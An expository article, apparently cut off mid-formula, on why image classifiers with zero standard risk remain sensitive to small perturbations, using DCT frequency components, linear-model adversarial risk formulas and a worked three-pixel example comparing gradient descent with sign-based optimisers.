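# Under-constrained frequency components: how a classifier with zero standard risk stays sensitive to small perturbations

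## Images as sums of frequencies, and two ways to measure error

An under-constrained frequency component is a wave pattern in the inputs of a machine-learning model to which the model can give almost any weight without doing noticeably worse on ordinary data. The idea belongs to the study of robustness, which is how a trained model behaves when its inputs change a little. Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture contains. They can make few mistakes on photographs like those they learned from and still fail when someone alters the photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Under-constrained frequency components are one explanation for these failures.

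Two classifiers can also score almost the same on ordinary photographs but very differently on altered ones. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained the same kind of network on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and changed only the training algorithm. On unmodified test photographs, the first version scored 89.44 per cent and the second slightly more, 89.75. With random noise of variance 0.05 added, the first still scored 67.23 per cent, but the second scored 29.05. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value, chosen to cause as many errors as possible, the scores were 47.23 and 39.43 per cent.

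The pattern extends beyond images and noise. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, and shows that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment. Newer systems are still fragile. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 succeeded on at least 79 per cent of 400 samples given to vision-language models, which take images and text together as input.

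The claim that many predictors do equally well is imprecise until we identify which quantities are free to vary. For images, a change of coordinates makes these quantities easy to find.

### The cosine transform on three pixels

An image with three pixels in a row might have brightness values x = (4, 3, 1). The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites these three numbers as amounts of three fixed patterns. In a row of d pixels, pattern k has the value √(αₖ/d) · cos(π(j + ½)k/d) at pixel j, where j and k run from 0 to d − 1, α₀ is 1 and every other αₖ is 2. For d = 3, the patterns are a flat one, (1, 1, 1)/√3; a ramp from bright to dark, (1, 0, −1)/√2; and an alternating one, (1, −2, 1)/√6.

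To find how much of a pattern the signal contains, multiply the two pixel by pixel and add:

| Pattern | Amount in (4, 3, 1) | Amount squared |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 8/√3 ≈ 4.62 | 21.33 |
| Ramp, (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 | 4.50 |
| Alternating, (1, −2, 1)/√6 | −1/√6 ≈ −0.41 | 0.17 |

These amounts are the signal's frequency components. If C is the matrix whose rows are the three patterns, the components are x̃ = Cx, where the tilde marks frequency coordinates.

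The squares in the last column add up to 26, as do the squares of the original pixels, 16 + 9 + 1. The two sums are equal for every x because each row of C has length one and any two rows are at right angles (multiply them entry by entry and the sum is zero). CᵀC is therefore the identity matrix, and Cx has the same squared length as x. This equality is called Parseval's identity. It means that the energy of a signal, the sum of its squared pixel values, can be divided exactly among the frequencies. In (4, 3, 1), the flat pattern carries 82 per cent of the energy and the alternating pattern less than 1 per cent. Because CᵀC is the identity, the transform is also reversible, and x = Cᵀx̃ recovers the pixels exactly.

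Even on a row of three pixels, the third pattern has a higher frequency than the second in a definite sense. Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, derives the patterns from a matrix that compares each pixel with its neighbours. The patterns are the matrix's eigenvectors, the vectors it stretches without turning, and they are at right angles because the matrix is symmetric. For three pixels, the stretching factors are 0, 1 and 3. When each pattern is scaled to length 1, its factor equals the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so ordering the patterns by frequency also orders them by roughness.

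A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, f(x, w) = ⟨w, x⟩. With w = (1, 0, 2), the output for our signal is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The weights are also a row of three numbers, so they have a transform too, w̃ = (3/√3, −1/√2, 3/√6). Multiplying w̃ by x̃ entry by entry and adding the products gives 8 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 6. The two results always agree because wᵀx = wᵀCᵀCx = ⟨w̃, x̃⟩. We can therefore describe a linear model by its pixel weights or its frequency weights without changing its predictions.

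### Where photographs keep their energy

For a square image X, the transform acts on the columns and then on the rows, giving X̃ = CXCᵀ. Each two-dimensional frequency pattern is the product of a vertical and a horizontal one. On a 3 × 3 image, the product of two flat patterns is a uniform grey, and the product of two alternating patterns is a small checkerboard with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1), all divided by 6. The patterns in between include gradients, stripes and blobs. Parseval's identity holds as before.

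Photographs spread their energy over these patterns very unevenly. Researchers usually describe the spread by the power spectrum, which *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) defines as the average, over a set of images, of the squared size of each frequency component. Most measurements use the Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT but uses sines as well as cosines. Power falls steeply as frequency f rises, approximately as 1/f^α with α near 2. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the first reports to 1987. One of them, Field's *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (1987), used six photographs taken around England and Greece, with no buildings or roads in view.

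Much larger collections have since given similar results, though the exponent varies. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a slope close to −2 in a standard set of nature photographs. *The Shape of Events* (2026) fitted α = 2.46 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection widely used in computer vision. *Flicker-DDPM* (2026) reports α = 2.70 for CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide. Each doubling of frequency divides a component's power by 4 at the textbook value of α = 2, by about 5.5 in ImageNet and by about 6.5 in CIFAR-10. The law describes power, which is the square of a component's magnitude. Ma and colleagues apply 1/f² to the magnitude itself, which would be a far steeper fall, since magnitude falls only as 1/f when power falls as 1/f².

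The high-frequency components are individually weak but numerous. On a square grid, three quarters of the DCT patterns lie in the upper half of the frequency range in at least one direction, so most of the numbers that describe a photograph are small. With α = 2, each doubling of frequency brings in four times as many components with a quarter of the power each, so the total energy per doubling stays about constant. This is one aspect of the scale invariance that Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, considered perhaps the most notable property of such images. Gaussian noise, by contrast, has a flat spectrum (*Spectral Evolution Search*, 2026). It adds as much energy to the finest checkerboard as to the broadest gradient, and at the highest frequencies it can easily exceed what the photograph itself contains.

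Image compression has relied on this imbalance for decades. MIT's *DCT and JPEG* (2025), a lecture on signal processing, gives the example of a block of 8 × 8 pixels that brightens smoothly towards one corner. Only three of its 64 DCT components are larger than a hundredth of the flat one, and those three are enough to redraw the block with little error. A JPEG encoder cuts a picture into such blocks, transforms each, divides every component by an entry in a fixed table and rounds to the nearest whole number. In the lecture's table, the entry is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest checkerboard. A component of size 45 therefore becomes 3 for the flat pattern (45/16 rounded) and 0 for the checkerboard (45/99 rounded). The table's values are based on the sensitivity of human sight, so JPEG relies both on fine patterns carrying little energy and on people seeing them poorly, but only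 the first has to hold for a classifier.

### Standard risk, adversarial risk and the budget

A test score on unmodified images estimates one kind of error. Write ℓ(x, y; w) for the loss of a model with weights w on an input x whose correct answer is y. In the linear analysis of Ma and colleagues it is half the squared error, ½(f(x, w) − y)². The standard risk is the expected loss over the distribution that the data come from:

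Rₛ(w) = E[ ℓ(X, Y; w) ].

The adversarial risk lets someone tamper with each input before the model receives it:

Rₐ(w) = E[ max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(X + Δx, Y; w) ].

Here Δx is the change to the input and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest allowed size of that change. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary can choose a different change for each input, knowing both the input and the model. Rₐ is never smaller than Rₛ, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged, but it can be much larger, even when Rₛ is zero.

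Testing with random noise measures a milder kind of error than adversarial risk, because the noise is not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. Attacks on a neural network search for damaging changes but may miss the worst one, so accuracy under attack is an optimistic estimate of accuracy under the worst change.

A budget requires a way to measure the size of a change, and three measures are in common use. Suppose the adversary adds Δx = (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) to the three-pixel signal. This change is a small multiple of the alternating pattern, so its frequency coordinates are (0, 0, 0.245).

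| Norm | Rule | In pixels | In frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Add the absolute values | 0.4 | 0.245 |
| l2 | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| l∞ | Take the largest absolute value | 0.2 | 0.245 |

Only the l2 norm is the same in both columns, as Parseval's identity guarantees when applied to the perturbation. The DCT rotates the coordinate axes (for three pixels, it also reflects them), which preserves ordinary length, the quantity l2 measures. The l1 and l∞ norms depend on the direction of the axes, so they can change. Under an l∞ budget of 0.2, the adversary could make this change if the budget applied to pixels but not if it applied to frequencies.

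An analysis that moves freely between pixels and frequencies therefore has to state its perturbation budget in l2, as Ma and colleagues do in their linear model. Many attacks on image classifiers instead limit the change to each pixel, which is an l∞ budget, and converting between the two gives only a loose bound. A change of up to ε in each of d values can have an l2 length of up to ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a budget of 8/255 per value allows an l2 length of about 1.74. A theorem about l2 perturbations is therefore only a guide to what an l∞ attack can do.

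### Brittle features and free components

Some fragile models depend on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but whose prediction a small perturbation can reverse. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) cites the example of an altered set of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel reveals the label. A model that has learned to use the pixel does well until someone removes it. Real photographs contain subtler cases, including fine textures that are almost invisible to people but that a classifier can use to predict many labels. A free component, by contrast, has zero energy in the data. It is absent from every training image, so it cannot predict anything, and standard risk is the same whatever weight the model gives it. Setting that weight to zero would not change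 accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas a model that stops using a non-robust feature usually loses some accuracy. Both can occur at high frequencies, so we cannot tell which of the two is responsible from a model's sensitivity to fine-grained noise alone.

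## Why zero error leaves some frequency weights free, and what they cost under attack

In a linear model, a short calculation shows exactly how much a free component increases the loss under attack. Ma and colleagues use a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. Each input x has d frequency components, which are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances σ₀², σ₁² and so on. Because the mean is zero, σᵢ² is also the average spectral energy at frequency i. The noiseless target is y = ⟨x, w*⟩, where w* is a fixed vector of true weights. As before, the model predicts ⟨x, w⟩ and the loss is half the squared error. From here on, inputs and weights are in frequency coordinates, written without the tilde, except where the text mentions pixels.

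### The set of zero-risk weights

On a single input the model's error is a = ⟨x, w⟩ − ⟨x, w*⟩ = Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*). Squaring this sum produces one term xᵢ²(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² for every frequency and a cross term for every pair of frequencies. The cross terms average to zero, because the components are independent and have mean zero. The standard risk is therefore

Rₛ(w) = ½ Σ σᵢ²(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

No term is negative, so the risk is zero only if every term is zero. This requires wᵢ to equal wᵢ* wherever σᵢ² is positive, but wᵢ can take any value where σᵢ² is zero, because the term is then zero regardless. The zero-risk solutions therefore form a line if one component is free, a plane if two are, and so on.

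Ma and colleagues test their analysis on three-pixel signals whose frequency components have variances (0.01, 0.0025, 0) and true weights (5, 10, 0). Every weight vector (5, 10, c) has zero standard risk, for any c. The third component is an alternating pattern that is absent from the data, so every signal satisfies x₀ − 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, and its middle pixel is the average of the outer two. A model can therefore add any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to its pixel weights without changing its output on any signal in the data. Collecting more signals does not help, since they satisfy the same equation. The slope of the standard risk with respect to c is zero everywhere, so the value of c after training depends on the training method and the starting weights.

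The earlier paper *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) avoids this problem by requiring the smallest variance to stay above a fixed positive number, so only one set of weights has the lowest standard risk.

### The worst perturbation

Now let an adversary add any Δx with l2 length at most ε, while the target keeps its original value y. The error becomes a + ⟨Δx, w⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the second part is at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of the weights, and it reaches that size only if Δx points along w or directly against it. The adversary chooses the direction that makes the error larger:

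Δx = ε · sign(a) · w/‖w‖.

(If a is zero, both directions are equally bad.) The loss is then ½(|a| + ε‖w‖)². To average it, expand the square. The error a is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance s² = Σ σᵢ²(wᵢ − wᵢ*)². This is twice the standard risk. The average of |a| is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. The adversarial risk is therefore

Rₐ(w) = ½s² + ε√(2/π)·s·‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖².

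Ma and colleagues print s² in the middle term, where it should be s. Both s and ε‖w‖ are sizes of an output error, and each term must be a product of two such sizes, so s² gives the middle term the wrong units. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give the formula with s, for a loss without the factor ½.

At a zero-risk solution, s = 0, so the slip has no effect and the adversarial risk is ½ε²‖w‖². In the example, ‖w‖² = 125 + c². With ε = 0.01, about 9 per cent of the typical length of a signal, the adversarial risk is 0.006 for c = 0, 0.011 for c = 10 and 0.51 for c = 100. A model that always outputs zero has a risk of 0.25, with or without an attack. The model with c = 100 makes no errors on ordinary signals, but its risk under this small attack is about twice as high as that.

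Ma and colleagues used ε = √2, which makes the adversarial risk equal to ‖w‖² at every zero-risk solution. This works for comparing two such models because the ratio of their adversarial risks is the same for every ε. But a perturbation of that size is more than twelve times as long as a typical signal, so the absolute risks in their experiment do not describe the effect of small perturbations.

Even with c = 0 the adversarial risk is not zero. The 125 remains because the definition holds the target fixed, although the attack on (5, 10, 0) changes only the two frequencies that determine it. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object to definitions of this kind because a model should not be penalized for changing its answer when a perturbation changes the right one. If the target moved with the input, so that the right answer became ⟨x + Δx, w*⟩, the worst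 loss at (5, 10, c) would be ½ε²c², which comes entirely from the free weight, and the model with c = 0 would be perfectly robust.

For an l2 budget, setting the free weights to zero is always an improvement, since s does not depend on them and ‖w‖ does. Whether the other weights should also move away from w* is less obvious. Shrinking them reduces ‖w‖ but makes s positive. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that w* remains the best choice as long as

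ε ≤ √(2/π) · ‖w*‖ / √(Σ wᵢ*²/σᵢ²).

Their proof requires positive variances, so in the example it applies only to the first two components, and the limit is about 0.043. Below that budget, (5, 10, 0) has both the lowest standard risk and the lowest adversarial risk, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy. This result depends on the corrected middle term, which grows in proportion to s, so even a slight move away from w* immediately adds to the risk. If the term grew with s² instead, a slight move would add a negligible amount, and shrinking the weights would lower the adversarial risk for every positive ε.

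### Components with a little energy

High-frequency components of photographs usually have little but nonzero energy. Suppose the true weight of such a component is zero and the model gives it a weight δ. This adds ½σ²δ² to the standard risk. Under attack, the last term of Rₐ by itself grows by ½ε²δ². The second increase is (ε/σ)² times the first, so when σ is far below ε, the weight adds little to the standard risk but much more to the risk under attack.

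If the alternating pattern in the three-pixel example has a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of zero, and ε stays at 0.01, a weight of 10 on the pattern adds 0.00005 to the standard risk. That is 0.02 per cent of the risk of always answering zero. The adversarial risk doubles, from 0.0063 to 0.0125. The last term of the formula contributes 0.005 of the increase, and the middle term contributes 0.0012. With the misprinted s², the middle term would be a hundred times smaller.

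The same comparison of σ with ε determines how much weight a robust model should give to components that do affect the target. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, a follow-up with the same main title, multiply each true weight by

σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + ε²)

and prove that the resulting model has the lowest possible adversarial risk for l2 attacks, up to a constant factor. A component with σ ten times ε keeps 99 per cent of its weight, one with σ equal to ε keeps half, and one with σ a tenth of ε keeps 1 per cent. A free component keeps nothing. (The formula is that of ridge regression, a standard penalty on large weights.) The constant factor does matter in particular cases. In the original example with ε = 0.01, the shrunken weights have an adversarial risk of 0.0078, somewhat worse than the 0.0063 of the unshrunken ones.

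Shrinking a weight can substantially increase prediction error if the component is informative, and even a low-energy component can be informative. Component i contributes σᵢ²wᵢ*² to the variance of the target. In the example, the ramp pattern has a quarter of the energy of the flat one, but its true weight is twice as large, so each accounts for half of the target's variance. A model that dropped the ramp would be less sensitive but would leave that half unexplained. Energy therefore determines how much a weight error of a given size increases prediction error, and the true weight determines how large the weight error is when the model ignores the component altogether.

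### The safest free weight depends on the norm

Zero is the safest value for a free weight under an l2 budget, but not necessarily under other norms. Scetbon and Dohmatob state the adversarial risk formula for any norm, replacing ‖w‖ with the dual norm, which is the largest change in output that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. The dual of l2 is l2. For an l∞ budget on pixels, the adversary can move every pixel by ε in the more damaging direction, so the output changes by ε times the sum of the absolute pixel weights, their l1 norm. For an l1 budget, the adversary does best to put the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is l∞.

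To apply this to the zero-risk solutions (5, 10, c), first convert them to pixel weights:

- first pixel: 9.96 + 0.41c
- middle pixel: 2.89 − 0.82c
- last pixel: −4.18 + 0.41c

At c = 0, the absolute values add up to 17.0. As c increases, the first weight grows and the last one moves towards zero at the same rate, so their changes cancel in the sum. The middle weight shrinks until it reaches zero at c = 3.54, where the sum is 14.1. Beyond that, the middle weight is negative and grows in size, so the sum rises again.

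| Free weight c | l2 norm (l2 budget) | l1 norm of pixel weights (l∞ budget) | Largest pixel weight (l1 budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.77 | 12.6 | 21.7 | **7.6** |
| 0 | **11.2** | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| 3.54 | 11.7 | **14.1** | 11.4 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 14.0 |

All these models give identical answers on the data. The bold entries are the lowest that any c can give. Adversarial risk is ½ε² times the square of the entry, so moving c from 0 to 3.54 lowers it by 31 per cent for an l∞ budget on pixels and raises it by 10 per cent for an l2 budget. For an l1 budget, the risk is lowest at a negative c.

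The safest values for the free weights depend on the norm used to bound the attack, but large free weights leave the classifier sensitive under an l∞ budget too. Sensitivity to an l∞ attack depends on the l1 norm of the pixel weights, which is never smaller than their l2 norm, and the l2 norm is at least |c|. Setting the free weights to zero is not exactly the safest choice for an l∞ attack, but it is a reasonable approximation when they would otherwise be large.

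### Tilting a classifier's boundary

A linear classifier for two classes predicts a class from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so an error in this value matters only if it changes the sign. The l2 distance from an input to the boundary between the classes is |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖. Adding weight to a free component increases the denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged for every input in the data, so the predicted labels stay the same while the boundary moves closer to all of these inputs.

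Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe this geometrically. If the data lie on a flat sheet, a boundary that crosses the sheet at right angles can tilt until it is almost parallel to the sheet, and still cross it along the same line. With zero variance in the direction of the tilt, no label changes at any angle short of 90 degrees. With a small variance a few do. For Gaussian data centred on the boundary, with variance v along the tilt and V across it, tilting from angle α to angle β changes the labels of a fraction

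(1/π)[arctan(√(v/V)·tan β) − arctan(√(v/V)·tan α)]

of the inputs. Tanay and Griffin give the case v/V = 10⁻⁶ with a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees, which changes 0.2 per cent of the labels. That tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. Going on to 89 degrees brings it more than fifty times closer and changes 1.8 per cent of the labels.

They define the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by comparison with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. If the classifier's boundary passes near the midpoint between the two averages, the strength is approximately the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. Tilting away from the centroid classifier may reduce errors. But if a classifier tilts further than the most accurate classifier does, there is always another classifier that is at least as accurate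 and less fragile. Tilting along free components causes this avoidable fragility.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) demonstrated this sensitivity on real images in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to separate threes from sevens in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then found the direction u in which the training images vary least and replaced the weights w with w + ku. If ⟨u, x⟩ is exactly zero for every natural image, the outputs for those images do not change. But the distance from an image x to the nearest input with the opposite output is 2|⟨w, x⟩|/‖w + ku‖, which tends to zero as k grows. In their five models, with k between 0 and 100, the test error stayed at 2.0 per cent while the perturbation needed to turn a three into a seven kept shrinking.

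MNIST is unusually well suited to this demonstration because some pixels near the edge are black in every image. Tanay and colleagues note that other standard datasets do not normally have such pixels. The free directions here are mostly unused pixels rather than frequencies, although the algebra is the same for both. The researchers added the fragility by hand, so the experiment proves that accurate but fragile classifiers exist but does not show that ordinary training finds them.

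Someone might still object that the attack alters the digit itself. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, exclude this possibility by counting only consistent attacks, which change the model's label and leave the true model's output exactly as it was. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ and an l2 budget, the probability that such an attack exists is

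2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and w⊥ is the part of the model's weights at right angles to the true weights. A free weight increases the numerator and adds nothing to the denominator. If the three-pixel model classifies by the sign of its output, w⊥ is (0, 0, c) and the denominator is 0.71. At ε = 0.01 a consistent attack exists for none of the inputs when c = 0, for 11 per cent when c = 10 and for 84 per cent when c = 100.

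### Many small weights on irrelevant features

Suggala and colleagues prove that many tiny weights can have the same effect as a large weight on one free component, even on features with plenty of energy. In their model, inputs have d features and belong to one of two equally likely classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Each input is yw* plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every feature. Only the first k entries of w* are non-zero, so the other d − k features are pure noise. The best possible classifier uses w* as its weights. Their classifier copies the first k weights and sets each of the others to +1/√(d − k) or −1/√(d − k).

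If ‖w*‖ is at least a certain constant, the altered classifier's error rate is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible rate. But its adversarial risk is at least 0.95 for any l∞ budget of 2‖w*‖²/√(d − k) or more. This risk counts an attack only if the best classifier assigns the input the same label before and after the attack.

The proof uses ‖w*‖² = 2 + 2√2, about 4.83. For class +1, the altered classifier's output has mean 4.83 and variance 5.83. The relevant features contribute 4.83 of that variance and the irrelevant ones contribute 1, because the squares of their weights add up to 1. The standard deviation is therefore 2.41, exactly half the mean, and the classifier is wrong 2.3 per cent of the time, against 1.4 per cent for the best one. The absolute values of the irrelevant weights add up to √(d − k), so an adversary who shifts every irrelevant feature by ε in the harmful direction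 lowers the output by ε√(d − k), which is 9.66 at the stated budget. This reverses every output between 0 and 9.66, a range of two standard deviations on either side of the mean that contains 95 per cent of the inputs. With a million irrelevant features, the shift in each is less than 0.01, compared with noise of standard deviation 1.

The irrelevant features in this theorem have as much noise as the relevant ones, so a large weight on them would ruin the classifier's accuracy. They are therefore not under-constrained components. The combination of their number and the l∞ budget makes them dangerous. The whole perturbation has an l2 length of 9.66 regardless of the number of features, which is more than twice the distance between the two class averages.

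A companion theorem sets the noise in the irrelevant features to zero and so makes them free. Every choice of weights on them then gives an optimal classifier, and Suggala and colleagues prove that weights left over from a random start can be enough for an adversarial risk of 0.95. (They print the standard risk in this case as 0, which has to mean the excess over the best classifier, because the classes still overlap.)

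Adding input dimensions does not by itself make a classifier more sensitive to small perturbations. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. To misclassify 99 per cent of the digits, an attack needed a perturbation with an l2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, roughly in proportion to the side of the image, and the changes were equally visible. Interpolation added dimensions, but the classifier trained on the larger images did not give them weights that a small perturbation could exploit.

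The regression result that free weights should be zero also holds for classification. Wang, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting*, study two Gaussian classes with some signal features and a "tail" of low-variance features that are pure noise. Their loss is 1 for a wrong answer and falls gradually to 0 as the answer becomes safer. For any l2 budget ε > 0, deleting the tail weights b from a nearly optimal classifier lowers the adversarial risk by at least a constant times ε‖b‖², even if the tail has zero variance. Without an attack, the gain from deleting zero-variance weights can vanish, so standard training need not remove them. The classifier must be nearly optimal because, if the signal weight has the wrong sign, noise from the tail can occasionally correct an answer, and deleting the tail then raises the risk.

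### Fragile classifiers with nothing to delete

Other fragile classifiers cannot be repaired so easily. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that adversarial excess risk is comparable to ordinary excess risk plus a term called boundary susceptibility, and that reducing this term can lower ordinary accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a simple example using square images with d pixels. Images in one class contain a vertical line and have a small amount a added to every pixel, while images in the other contain a horizontal line and have the same amount subtracted. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels to measure brightness. A uniform change of l2 length a√d is enough to reach the boundary, and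 a can be arbitrarily small. Yet this is the most robust of all linear classifiers with zero risk. Its weights lie entirely on the uniform pattern, the lowest frequency, which carries the only class information a linear model can use.

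## How the optimiser sets the free weights

Optimisers (training algorithms) differ in how they use slopes to calculate each step, so the choice of optimiser can affect the free weights even though the standard risk doesn't depend on them. On the three-pixel signals, two simple optimisers start from the same weights, but one finishes with a free weight of 0.02 and the other with −4.30. Both make almost no error on the data.

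### Gradient descent leaves free weights where they start

Gradient descent (GD) subtracts from each weight the slope of the risk with respect to that weight, multiplied by a step size η. For the standard risk ½ Σ σᵢ²(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², the slope is σᵢ²eᵢ, where eᵢ = wᵢ − wᵢ* is the error in the weight. One step changes the error from eᵢ to eᵢ − ησᵢ²eᵢ, so after t steps it is

eᵢ(t) = (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ eᵢ(0).

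Ma and colleagues choose η small enough to keep ησᵢ² below 1 for every component, so every error with positive σᵢ² shrinks steadily to zero. For a free component the factor is 1, so the weight never changes. The weight also stays fixed under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a random sample of the data, because the slope for a single example is the model's error on it times the input x, and x has no component at the free frequency.

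The optimiser learns weakly constrained components, but slowly. With η = 0.01, the value in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the error in the flat pattern's weight halves about every 6,900 steps and the ramp's about every 27,700. If the alternating pattern had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of zero, its error would take about 69 million steps to halve. A larger η speeds up learning for every component, but the flat pattern limits η to less than 100. Near that limit, the ramp's error halves every two or three steps, while the alternating pattern's error would still take about 6,900 steps to halve. In photographs, at the textbook slope of the power spectrum, a component at 16 times the frequency has 1/256 of the power, so it takes about 256 times as long to learn.

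Slow learning is harmless, or even helpful, if the weights start at zero. The weight after t steps is then wᵢ*(1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ), which stays small for low-energy components if training stops early, much like the shrunken weights of robust regression. Free weights stay at zero, the safest value for an l2 budget. But if the weights start at random values, the low-energy weights keep most of their initial values and the free weights keep theirs entirely.

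The cost of a random start grows with the number of free components. Suppose there are m of them, each with a starting weight of mean zero and variance v. The expected adversarial risk after training is then

½ε²(Σ wᵢ*² + mv),

where the sum runs over the components that carry energy. In the three-pixel example that sum is 125, so with v = 1 it would take 125 free components to double the adversarial risk. Ma and colleagues conclude that the risk can be large when most frequencies are free. That holds if v stays fixed as the images get larger. Common initialisation schemes instead make v inversely proportional to the number of inputs. With v = 2/d, for example, mv can never exceed 2, however many of the d components are free.

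### Why taking signs moves a frequency that has no slope

Sign gradient descent (signGD) uses only the sign of each slope, so every weight with a non-zero slope moves up or down by exactly η. Ma and colleagues study it as a simplified form of Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks. Adam divides a running average of recent slopes by the square root of a running average of their squares. If both averages include only the latest slope g, the ratio is g/√(g²) = g/|g|, which is the sign of g.

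The effect of taking signs depends on the coordinates, and training normally works on pixel weights. In the three-pixel example, the slopes for the three pixels are

A + B, A and A − B, where A = σ₀²e₀/√3 and B = σ₁²e₁/√2.

The slopes at the three pixels are A + B, A and A − B, where A comes from the flat pattern and B from the ramp. They contain none of the alternating pattern, because (A + B) − 2A + (A − B) = 0, but a step based on their signs can contain some. If |A| is larger than |B|, all three slopes have the same sign and the step is flat. If |B| is larger, the two outer pixels have opposite signs and the middle one has the sign of A. For example, the signs could be (−1, −1, 1), which contain (−1 + 2 + 1)/√6, or 0.82, of the alternating pattern. The free weight then moves by 0.82η even though its slope is zero, and the free pattern receives 22 per cent of the step's energy.

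Longer signals behave similarly. Taking the sign of a sine wave turns it into a square wave, and about 19 per cent of a square wave's energy lies at higher frequencies than the original's. Some of the weights at those frequencies may be free.

If signGD worked on frequency weights instead, the slope for each free weight would be exactly zero, so the weight would not move. GD gives the same model in either set of coordinates, because the transform only rotates or reflects its steps. SignGD moves free weights only when the free direction mixes several of the coordinates in which it takes signs. It would not move the weight of a pixel that is black in every image, such as one at the edge of the MNIST images, because the slope for that weight is always zero.

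### The three-pixel run, step by step

Ma and colleagues start every optimiser from frequency weights (0.01, −0.01, 0.02) and use a fixed step size of 0.01. The variances are (0.01, 0.0025, 0) and the true weights are (5, 10, 0). We can follow signGD by hand if we use exact slopes instead of estimating them from 1,000 random signals at each step, as they did.

At the start, A is −0.0288 and B is −0.0177. All three pixel slopes are negative, so each step raises every pixel weight by 0.01. This changes only the flat weight, which rises by 0.0173 at each step, while |A| falls by 0.0001 at each step. After 112 steps, |A| drops below |B| and the slope of the last pixel becomes positive.

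From then on, the first two pixel weights rise and the last one falls. Each step adds 0.0058 to the flat weight and 0.0141 to the ramp weight, and subtracts 0.0082 from the free weight. Both |A| and |B| shrink, but |A| shrinks faster, so the signs do not change until the flat weight passes its target of 5. That takes another 529 steps and brings the free weight to 0.02 − 529 × 0.00816, or −4.30.

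| Step | Flat weight | Ramp weight | Free weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 112 | 1.95 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 641 | 5.00 | 7.47 | −4.30 |
| 819 | 5.00 | 9.99 | −4.30 |

After step 641, the flat weight alternates between slightly too high and slightly too low. The free weight moves up and down with it by 0.0082 but no longer drifts, and nothing in the data pulls it back. Meanwhile, the ramp weight climbs the rest of the way. The standard risk is then at most about 0.000001, compared with 0.25 for a model that always outputs zero.

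SignGD is also much faster than GD. After 819 steps with the same step size, GD has removed 8 per cent of the flat weight's error and 2 per cent of the ramp's. To remove 99 per cent, it needs about 46,000 steps for the flat weight and about 184,000 for the ramp. But when GD finishes, its free weight is still 0.02.

The squared l2 norm of the weights is about 143.3 for signGD and 125.0 for GD, so signGD's adversarial risk is 1.146 times as high as GD's. Ma and colleagues also measured a ratio of 1.146 in their run with sampled data. Adam and RMSProp, a similar optimiser, also finished with near-zero standard risk and a higher adversarial risk than GD. Adam's free weight grew as signGD's did until the flat weight reached its target and began to oscillate.

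For small steps and a start near zero, the free weight moves by √3(σ₁²/σ₀²)|w₁*| in total, which is 4.33 here. The ratio of the two adversarial risks is then

1 + 3(σ₁²/σ₀²)² · w₁*²/(w₀*² + w₁*²),

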